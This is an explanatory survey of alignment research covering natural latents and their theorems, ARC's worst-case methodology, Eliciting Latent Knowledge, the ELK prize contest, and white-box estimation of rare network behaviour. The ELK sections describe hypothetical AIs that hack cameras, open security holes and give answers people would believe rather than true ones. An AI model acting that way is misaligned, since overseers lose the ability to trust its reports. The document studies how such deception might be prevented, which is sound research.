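An instruction such as "shut down safely" works only if the machine's concepts roughly match those of the person giving it. Wentworth thinks many of these concepts will match. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a short outline of his view, he describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far from it. He hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones.

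The brick wall that Wentworth used to defend mutual information also illustrates this hypothesis. People who come across the wall in different ways will all learn roughly how high it is, but not whether it has an odd number of bricks. If they each need a short description of the wall, they will probably all mention its height without having to agree on this in advance. A commenter objected that the odd brick might have effects too complicated for people to trace, and that a superintelligence might trace them.

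In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth tested the idea on simulated networks of normally distributed variables. He calculated which combinations of the variables in one neighbourhood carried information about each of two distant neighbourhoods. Three combinations were probably enough to capture that information in each case, and two of the three were almost the same for both distant neighbourhoods, with correlations of about 0.996. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the networks were simple enough to describe with linear algebra, and nothing in them had to learn a concept.

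### Two conditions

A later post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, describes a good abstraction as one that appears in many different places. A gear's rotation is an example, because we can work it out from any chunk of the gear. Once we know the rotation, knowing how the metal rattles in one chunk doesn't help us predict the rattling in a distant one.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell turned these two properties into a definition. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. A latent is natural over several parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

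- **Mediation:** the parts are independent once we know the latent. The error is the information they still share, in bits.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone reveals the latent. The error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see one part.

Suppose two records contain two bits each. The first bit is a coin toss that both records share, and the second is a separate toss for each record. We can then try several latents:

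| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, first record | Redundancy error, second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The whole first record | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Whether the four bits contain an odd number of ones | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The shared bit is an exact natural latent. An empty latent leaves the connection between the records unexplained, and the whole first record contains too much information. Parity, in the last row, is worse than an empty latent. It can't be determined from either record alone, and knowing it creates a new connection between the records, because anyone who knows the parity and one record can work out the other.

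Real cases are rarely exact. If the second record has the shared bit wrong 1% of the time, we can use the first record's copy of the bit as the latent. The mediation error is still 0, but the second record leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the latent. An empty latent would have a mediation error of 0.92 bits, so the bit is a much better choice. If the second record is wrong 11% of the time, each latent has a total error of about half a bit, and neither is close to natural.

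*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die with an unknown bias that is rolled 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the two sets of rolls are independent once the bias is known. The bias is therefore approximately natural if rounded to a precision that 500 rolls can reveal. The parity of the total number of sixes fails to be natural for the same reasons as the parity of the records.

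They also work through a coin with an unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Whether the first batch had a majority of heads can nearly always be predicted from the second, with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. But the majority isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. The number of heads in one batch carries about 3.9 bits of information about the number in the other, and the majority accounts for less than one of those bits.

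### When one mind can translate another

Wentworth and Lorell apply the definition to two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that someone could calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses. They assume that each latent satisfies mediation, meaning that it fully explains how the two parts are connected, and prove that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

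The exact version has a short proof. Alice can read her natural latent from either part. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, the two parts are independent, so her two readings are independent too. But the readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant. So Bob's latent determines Alice's.

No other latent would work, because Bob could use either the whole first part or the whole second part as his latent. Both are allowed, since the parts are independent once we know one of them completely. Alice's latent must therefore be calculable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

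The theorem also covers approximate cases. If Alice's latent has a redundancy error of at most r and Bob's has a mediation error of m, then knowing his latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about hers. For the faulty record, this bound is 0.16 bits if Bob's latent mediates perfectly.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same two parts. They must also make the same predictions, which two real minds rarely do. The guarantee holds only from Bob's latent to Alice's, unless Bob's is natural too, and natural latents don't always exist.

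### Tiny mixtures

In practice, it would be enough for similar predictions to lead to similar latents. Wentworth (2024) showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that they don't always do so when similarity is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

His counterexample is a channel that carries a million random bits. It either copies its input perfectly or is broken and produces a million unrelated bits. Alice is almost certain that it works and assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ that it is broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and assigns the same probability that it works. Their predictions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, because it would take roughly that much evidence to turn one view into the other.

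The message is a nearly perfect natural latent for Alice, while the empty latent is nearly perfect for Bob because he expects no connection between input and output. Each has an error of only about a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. A longer message and a smaller probability would make the errors as small as we like, while the gap between the latents would grow exponentially faster than the divergence.

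Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is enough disagreement that a single transmission would almost certainly show who was right. Wentworth conceded that the two sets of predictions are intuitively very different, and that one might measure closeness in another way. He was reluctant to give up divergence because he hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which uses the same mathematics.

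Several readers doubted that the example was a problem. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the brain, so a little evidence sometimes *should* change people's concepts a lot. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep one latent for a working channel and another for a broken one, along with a probability for each. Alice and Bob would then have the same concepts and disagree only about those probabilities.

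This reply seems right for the channel, but it requires a mind to do more than find one natural latent. Wentworth also considered adding a condition to the definition. A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, deals with latents that stay natural when the odds of the hypotheses change. Bob's empty latent would fail that requirement because it leaves about half a million bits unexplained at even odds.

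### The resampling theorem

The theorem that failed concerned a looser definition. In the version above, which Wentworth and Lorell call deterministic, each part must reveal the latent. In the stochastic version, once we know one part, the other must add no information about the latent. If we attach an independent coin toss to the bit that the two records share, the result is still a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because neither record contains any information about the toss.

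A reader gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature might affect both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you can learn as much about the temperature from the mirror as from your skin, the temperature can be a stochastic natural latent even though neither reveals it exactly. The deterministic latent would be coarser, such as whether the temperature is above the point at which the mirror changes. This works only if your skin changes at about the same point.

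Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and that August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected to build nearly all their later work on this result. In a note introducing *Natural Latents*, they said that an earlier version of that paper used stochastic latents and needed an ugly caveat throughout.

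Their proof relied on another theorem, from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. To resample the temperature, we look only at the mirror and draw a temperature at random from those it makes likely. Your skin can't add anything about the new temperature once we know the mirror, because we ignored your skin when we drew it. The theorem said that the mirror would also add little once we know your skin. If both original errors were at most ε, the new one would be at most 9ε. The argument had three steps:

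1. **Shrink the errors.** Replace the latent with one that is usually blank. If it keeps its value one time in a thousand, every error falls to a thousandth of its size, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. **Turn divergence into distance.** A Taylor expansion writes a quantity as a sum of terms in higher and higher powers of a small difference. Keeping only the first term that matters makes the divergence twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
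3. **Add up the distances.** Three short steps lead from one distribution to the other. The total distance is at most three times the longest step, and squaring it gives the factor of 9.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the fault after about 20 hours of working through the proof for a Dovetail project. Dropping the later terms is safe only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. The first step makes both probabilities small but leaves their ratio unchanged.

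For example, suppose an outcome has a probability of 1% under one distribution and 0.01% under the other. The divergence is 0.0362 nats, but the approximation gives 0.0162, less than half. If we divide both probabilities by 1,000, the divergence and the approximation both become about 1,000 times smaller. The approximation is still less than half the true value, because the later terms that the proof dropped never become negligible relative to the one it kept.

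Besides the flaw in the proof, Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. With Lorell's help they then found cases where the factor has no limit, so replacing the theorem's factor of 9 with a larger number wouldn't have made the theorem true. Wentworth and Lorell checked the work in public over the following days, and soon estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

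### What the computers missed

Wentworth and Lorell tested the theorem numerically before they published it. Their search for the worst case suggested a factor of about 8, below 9. They also came across cases like the counterexample, in which nearly all the probability falls on one outcome, but took them for rounding errors. Gillen assumed the same at first and spent a day looking for the mistake in his code. He and Harwood were convinced only after they switched to sympy, which can calculate to any precision. Sympy then turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost precision, so they moved to Mathematica.

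The search failed because the worst cases are extreme, so the numerical evidence was weakest where the proof was wrong. One of the strengthened counterexamples uses probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰, which a random search would never try and ordinary computer arithmetic handles badly.

### Changing the measure

Lorell (2025) published a repair at the end of October, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. To calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence of two distributions, we average them, find the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from the average, and take the mean of the two results. The divergence equals the information that one observation gives about which distribution it came from, if both were equally likely beforehand.

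Its square root is a true distance, so the argument from adding up distances works without a Taylor expansion. If the original errors are all at most ε, each error after resampling is at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε. This is the same factor as in the failed theorem, and it now covers mediation as well as redundancy. Lorell's numerical tests found no violation, and neither did a search that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for a reader, who admitted to not having read the code.

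The new measure is less sensitive to rare events. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coin that lands heads 1% of the time and the one that never does was infinite, but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.005 bits. That makes proofs easier, but it also obscures the fact that a single head would rule out the second coin. Lorell said the new measure looks somewhat ad hoc by comparison and that he wanted a better justification for it. One reader defended the old measure because it gives how much worse predictions get when they use the wrong distribution, which minds have a reason to keep small.

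The tiny mixtures look different under the new measure too. Since one transmission would almost certainly show whether the channel works, Alice's and Bob's predictions are almost 1 bit apart, the maximum. They no longer count as similar, so it isn't surprising that their latents differ.

### The conjecture, a year later

The original conjecture, with its original measure, was still open. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents that they could find for small distributions. The deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic latent's. They nearly proved this for two variables that each behave like a fair coin.

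They had hoped to prove the general case with two simple latents, an empty one and a copy of one variable. A commenter pointed out a barrier, which the two records above illustrate. The empty latent and a copy of either record each have an error of 1 bit, while using the shared bit as the latent gives no error.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that the total deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and the proof also works for that version, which makes it unlikely that the models proved something subtly different. Other people, also using language models, have since reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two variables. The factor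 can't be lower than about 1.95, so the earlier searches had again missed the worst case.

A factor of 96 is too large for most practical purposes. If a stochastic latent for two one-bit records has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is only slightly better than the 1 bit an empty latent guarantees. The proof is also so tangled that Lorell didn't try to explain it in prose. People working on it hope a proof with a factor near 2 would show why the conjecture is true.

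A stronger version of the conjecture is false, as shown by a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 found for a reader. It has two one-bit records that disagree 1% of the time, and a latent that copies the first record one time in ten and is otherwise blank. The latent's stochastic redundancy error is 0.008 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.08 bits, ten times as much, and making the copies rarer increases the ratio without limit. The theorem still holds because it compares total errors, so a deterministic latent can offset a slightly larger mediation error with a smaller redundancy error.

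### Does the definition fit the concept?

The resampling theorem was about how two versions of a definition are related, so its failure is no reason to think that temperature is a bad abstraction or that parity is a good one. The translation theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't use resampling. Tiny mixtures are more relevant to the concept, because the hypothesis is about real minds, whose predictions always differ a little.

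To test the fit, we need cases where the definition and the concept might disagree, such as the two hashes from the counterexample to mutual information. Each hash determines the random number X behind them, and the hashes are independent given X. X is therefore an exact natural latent, but no realistic mind could find it from the hashes. This is a false positive if the concept is meant to cover the summaries that minds converge on. A commenter asked whether information is absent or just too hard to compute, and the definition can't distinguish the two.

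A false negative would be a concept that people share even though it isn't a natural latent over anything. Oddness looks like a candidate, but a defender could reasonably say that people learned it from arithmetic, where it matters in many places, rather than from walls. However, if defenders could always find some set of parts over which a shared concept was a natural latent, the hypothesis would predict very little.

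Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that minds converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Neural networks contain many interpretable features, and researchers can sometimes merge parts of different networks successfully. But today's networks learn largely from human-made text and pictures, so some of the agreement may come from the data.

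The training method alone can also make networks' representations agree. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that standard training leads simplified networks to the same internal representation, apart from a rotation, even when the networks differ in size and training data. Most of the equally good solutions don't match in this way, so convergence in these networks doesn't show that the world favours one representation.

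Better evidence would come from systems that differ in both their data and their training methods. Researchers could first calculate which natural latents exist in an environment, then check whether the systems represent those latents more often than other summaries that are equally useful for the task. Stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset, because researchers can search for three variables where each mediates between the other two. The tests would also have to include concepts such as manipulation, which a machine may represent very differently from us even if it shares our concept of temperature.

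## Alignment proposals tested by stories of failure

Even if a machine shares our concept of manipulation, we still have to get it to report honestly when manipulation is happening. The Alignment Research Center has worked on this by trying to imagine a case in which each training method fails, much as other researchers test definitions.

Christiano (2021) describes the approach in *My research methodology*. He wants to avoid "egregiously misaligned" AI systems, which strategically deceive people and resist correction. Most ideas for doing this depend on what neural networks happen to learn, which is hard to predict, so he looks for a training method that would work whatever the networks learn. The method must also be competitive, meaning it adds little cost and gives up little ability. Otherwise people would have a reason to use an unsafe method.

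### The method as a procedure

1. Propose a training method.
2. Tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system, or one that can't compete.
3. Add detail to the story, such as what the network learned and how it fools people. If the details contradict each other or known facts, drop the story and look for another.
4. If the story holds up, revise or replace the training method and return to step 2.
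5. If no story comes to mind, add detail to the training method, because a precise proposal is easier to attack.

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which is a low bar. When every method seems doomed, he may add an assumption about the world that rules some stories out. In Lakatos's terms he is then rejecting the case, but he wants such assumptions stated openly so that people can dispute them.

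Shah liked the approach but doubted that he could use it himself. He could say of any training method that the network learns a rule that works in every situation its designers considered and fails in one they missed. Christiano replied that the story must also explain what the rule is and why its failure kills people. He keeps adding detail until he is convinced that the rest could be filled in, and he agreed that this takes judgment. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a method has failed, as Lakatos's pupils disagreed about whether a picture frame was a polyhedron.

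Christiano is willing to consider networks that nobody expects to encounter, such as one that predicts the world by simulating its physics. A method meant to work whatever a network learns must work for these too, and they are easier to reason about than realistic ones. Thinking of one way a method could fail is also often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice.

The best outcome would be a precise method for which nobody can tell a story of failure. Researchers would then build it and see how it works. Christiano would also count as a success a general argument that the task is impossible. He would look for one by combining the stories of how particular methods fail into a single story in which they all fail. This might reveal what any working method has to assume about the world. In 2021 he gave a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method that appears to work.

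### Three proposals and their stories

Christiano's first example is human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. In the story of failure, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that changes some configuration files, creating security holes nobody notices, and sends a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The AI chooses this plan because the cameras would then show fake footage, which can look better than any real future.

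Iterated amplification is meant to help the raters. AI assistants break a hard question into smaller ones, answer those and combine the answers, so they might point out consequences that people missed. But suppose the AI found its model of the world by gradient descent on a huge amount of video. The model can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The search was too long to repeat for each question and produced too many intermediate results to store, so nobody can divide the work among assistants. People must either give up the model and fall behind competitors, or trust it and risk the hacked cameras again.

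Imitative generalization is meant to fix this. The designers search only among models that people can understand, perhaps with help, and choose one that people find plausible and can use to predict the next pixel of the video. The designers hope people who can use such a model can also work out whether a camera has been hacked.

Christiano first imagined an AI whose model contained only atoms. It predicted what people would do by simulating the atoms in their bodies, and it read the video data off the simulated atoms of the computer that stored it. People who followed the calculation could predict every pixel, but they wouldn't know which atoms made up a camera or a thief. A search that scored models by the accuracy of their predictions, minus a penalty for length, wouldn't supply this information either, because an appendix explaining which arrangements of atoms are people would make the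 model longer without improving any prediction.

Adding detail showed that this story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world being simulated, so it would have to keep track of all its own atoms, and everything around it, using only those atoms. No computer can store that much information.

The problem returns in a less extreme story. The AI can't simulate everything in full, so it models some parts of the world more roughly, using concepts that could be finer than ours or alien to us. Translating these into human terms would still lengthen the model without improving its predictions. The failure requires only that the AI can predict pixels without human concepts, so it can occur without a perfect simulation of physics. Christiano concluded that this version could happen, and went back to improving the method.

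One reader asked why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict anything they cared about and then tell the AI to search again. They probably would notice, but a better search would have to reward true statements about hidden facts, and people can check statements only against what they see.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, treated this difficulty as a separate problem and worked through many more rounds. They imagine a diamond in a vault with so many sensors and mechanical devices that only an AI can operate it. A part of the AI called the predictor predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the resulting video so well.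 The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence, but this would not ensure honest answers to harder questions, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

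| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the translator give different answers only in the last case, which people can't label correctly because they would be fooled too. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better than the translator because it repeats those mistakes.

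To work out the consequences, Christiano and colleagues assume the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. For example, people might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter would look through the points until it found the diamond. Real networks are messier, but failing in this simple case is enough to rule out a method.

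The research then becomes a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a case in which it could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder first tries to improve the training answers:

- **Let an insider give the answers.** A person operates the vault and secretly tries to fool the people watching. Suppose there are 100 security holes that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observer considers only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's answers would penalize a reporter that copies the observer. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful person, one who checks all 100. It still misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.
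- **Let AI assistants extend human knowledge.** People could then understand the transistors. But gradient descent may find useful patterns much more cheaply than any process resembling science. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. Assistants good enough to teach people everything the predictor knows could be too expensive to compete.
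- **Give people the best model that gradient descent can find.** This is imitative generalization, and it fails as before, since the best model may have no variable for "diamond".

The builder therefore accepts that both reporters may give the same answers in training, and looks for a penalty that is larger for the human simulator.

| Penalize a reporter for... | Why this might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
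|---|---|---|
| Being complicated | A translator needs only a dictionary, not a whole model of human thought | With a big enough predictor, the dictionary is longer than the model of human thought |
| Computing for a long time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating human reasoning might not take long |
| Using results that the predictor computes late | The predicted video comes last | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
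| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one | It can check for the intended predictor and talk nonsense to any other |
| Giving inconsistent answers across cases | Separate lies may not fit together | It can work out which answers will look consistent |

For example, suppose imitating a person takes a million-bit program, and the dictionary needs ten bits for each variable in the predictor. With 10,000 variables the dictionary takes 100,000 bits, so the penalty for complexity favours honesty. With a million variables it takes ten million bits, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

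The story in the third row involves a cleverer thief, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the thief will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can stop at that point and report that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues never define "knowledge". They count a counterexample only if the question is straightforward, the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, and the AI clearly has the right answer. They expect to have made a lot of progress by the time anyone can argue about whether an AI "really knew" something. Leaving the term undefined seems reasonable, because all the failures above are clear cases and a definition wouldn't have prevented any of them. It would be a weakness if they claimed success,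 because the doubtful cases would then matter.

The researchers didn't consider themselves stuck. Proposals to penalize computing time and inconsistency held up better than the others, because the breaker could only suggest that there are probably ways to cheat that incur little penalty. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

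### What the contest produced

The Center then invited the public to play the builder. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal had to handle every counterexample described so far, forcing the breaker to invent a new one. The Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The Center had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

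One winning idea was to require continuity, illustrated by a series of thieves who each put up a screen showing a fake picture of the vault. The first takes a second to do it, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth is so fast that the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same report about the ninth and tenth thieves, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Designers could therefore penalize sudden changes, but this works only if the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways. If it represents them as sentences, a change as small as adding the word "not" can completely change the meaning.

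The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, since true information is useful. However, a reporter could encode useful information in false answers. Entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the wording of the answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could still encode enough information in its answers about facts that people couldn't check.

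Other entrants proposed rejecting any reporter that someone could easily adapt to predict human beliefs. This proposal earned only an honorable mention, because a human simulator might be so scrambled that nobody could adapt it for any purpose.

None of the proposals solved the problem. The Alignment Research Center said that some contained ideas or counterexamples new to its researchers, but that most explored approaches they had already considered. This is some evidence that the researchers hadn't overlooked an easy answer, though the entrants had all read the same report, which may have influenced the approaches they tried.

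### Objections

Christiano agrees with the common objection that real networks don't learn anything as simple as a physics simulation or a Bayesian network, but he expects powerful networks to do some things that resemble simple reasoning. He doubts that a method that can't handle simple reasoning will handle complex reasoning, and he has seen no proposal that works *because* networks are messy. If a method works only in simple cases, he will move on to harder ones.

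This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Christiano would still reject a method that worked on every network people will ever train but failed on an imaginary one. He accepts this drawback because, as *Eliciting latent knowledge* explains, a method that works on systems about as capable as people could stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. How much weight this reason deserves depends on how fast AI improves and how clear the early warnings are.

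Others think that no method can work in the worst case, a possibility Christiano calls one of his biggest concerns. He is optimistic partly because researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also feels that egregious misalignment should be avoidable. He compares it to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer has started sending your keystrokes to a stranger, which careful programmers should be able to prevent without knowing every fact about compression. This analogy explains his hope but is little evidence for it. A commenter objected that programmers already know how to write safer code, whereas nobody can yet sketch an AI design that avoids egregious misalignment.

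The last objection is that arguments on paper miss what happens in practice. Christiano expects practical work eventually to need far more resources than theory, even if the theory succeeds. He also sees about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight will come, so he wants to do both kinds of work at once. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed to cryptography, where systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that a theorist could usually have described the attack in advance, because it was outside the proof's stated scope. He would still want people to attack a method with hostile inputs and deliberately bad versions of its training before relying on it.

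### Estimating behavior from weights

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the vault problem as sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. The Center has since adopted a goal that is easier to test. Its researchers want to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic, then train the network to make that estimate as small as possible.

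The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. This method, called sampling, is impractical for very rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

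The Center's researchers believe that an estimator with a short explanation of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. With N random inputs, the average squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by N. Under their matching sampling principle, the estimator can match that error in the time it takes to run the network N times.

The first version of this principle was flawed because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The repaired version requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and a short explanation generally cannot contain all the answers.

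The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior it has seen. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, giving an average of about 0.0001, unless it found a reason for the pattern. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", even though this is the only requirement that ordinary sampling doesn't already meet.

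Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random, untrained weights. An MLP is a simple network made of layers of units.

For example, suppose a unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output can be calculated as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues carry this kind of calculation through the network layer by layer. They track each unit's average, how units vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

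In networks with 256 units per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They proved that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough, though the proof covers only certain kinds of unit. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code is slower in practice than one would expect from the counts.

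Rare events matter more for safety. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a typical error below 30%. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

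The Center then opened a contest to improve the method on deeper networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set a target of 32 layers of 256 units and raised the total prize money to more than $150,000. The next phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

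Trained networks are much harder, because training coordinates the weights in ways that a method built for random weights doesn't account for. The random networks with four hidden layers had 327,680 weights. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with only 432 parameters, yet researchers say that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

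Analysing a finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. The scrambled human simulator in the contest poses the same difficulty. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers explains that it plans to respond by watching a network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. He says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to do this. In his view, good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

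He also describes a more direct successor to the vault problem, which is to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when a video shows a diamond because someone hacked the camera. That work is mostly on hold. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture that a counterexample could refute.

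## How much examples and toy models can settle

Most of the tests so far needed only an invented case and some arithmetic. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that researchers in his field don't need experiments at this stage either. Many people disagree with him, partly because it is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether a definition no longer matches the real world.

### Thinking without experiments

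Altair compares being asked what experiments he plans to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. A chemist has to collect data because everyday observations fit many theories of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms that engineers wrote. They don't know what follows from those laws, such as what share of systems will seek power whatever their goals. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he thinks current models don't display the phenomenon he is studying. He therefore believes researchers lack "understanding of the information we already have", and that the answers follow from what they know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from axioms.

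Altair compares this with the theory of computation. He doubts that Archimedes could have worked it out, because nothing in Archimedes' life pointed toward the idea of a computing machine. Mathematicians in Charles Babbage's time could have done so without inventing the transistor. Altair also doubts that Alan Turing, while writing his 1936 paper, ever got stuck on a problem that an experiment would have solved.

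Altair had written that Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Two readers recalled that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that his practical work came later. They seem to be right, and Altair said he wasn't very confident. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing reasoned about what such a person could do with pencil and paper. This partly supports Altair, since everyone has familiar examples of agents to reason about too. But some of the best evidence for Turing's definition was that Alonzo Church and others had defined computability in quite different ways, and all the definitions covered exactly the same functions. Proposed definitions of an optimizer still disagree about whether a bottle cap counts as one.

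In the longest reply to Altair's post, a now-anonymous reader pointed out that researchers can already study humans and easily question current AI models. The reader asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous systems if it predicts nothing about either. Soares expects those systems to be a tangle of makeshift parts without a separate goal, so they may have more in common with humans than with an ideal agent. The reader also thought that people overrate elegance because they hear about the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat formalization. Nobody has the data to say which aspects of human or machine thinking fit the description of an agent well.

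The reader quoted an old exchange in which someone argued that the astronomers who insisted on circular orbits were wrong but on the right track, while those who said no simple rule existed had no way to make progress. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied that this reasoning works for planets, but that people studying what makes us happy might waste years on elegant equations. Ngo then joined the discussion to say he had changed his mind and now thinks we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

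Another reader, aysja, listed concepts that people had reached largely by thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's instantaneous velocity, information theory and the Turing machine. Aysja added that most experiments produce nothing useful too, and that a high failure rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The anonymous reader replied that the ideas in physics lasted because other people tested them and rejected the wrong ones.

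One of aysja's examples supports both of them. In the 1940s, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that genes must be made of an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose pattern doesn't repeat, because a repeating pattern can't store much information. He was right about the kind of thing to look for, but biologists needed experiments to identify it as DNA and X-ray images to work out its structure.

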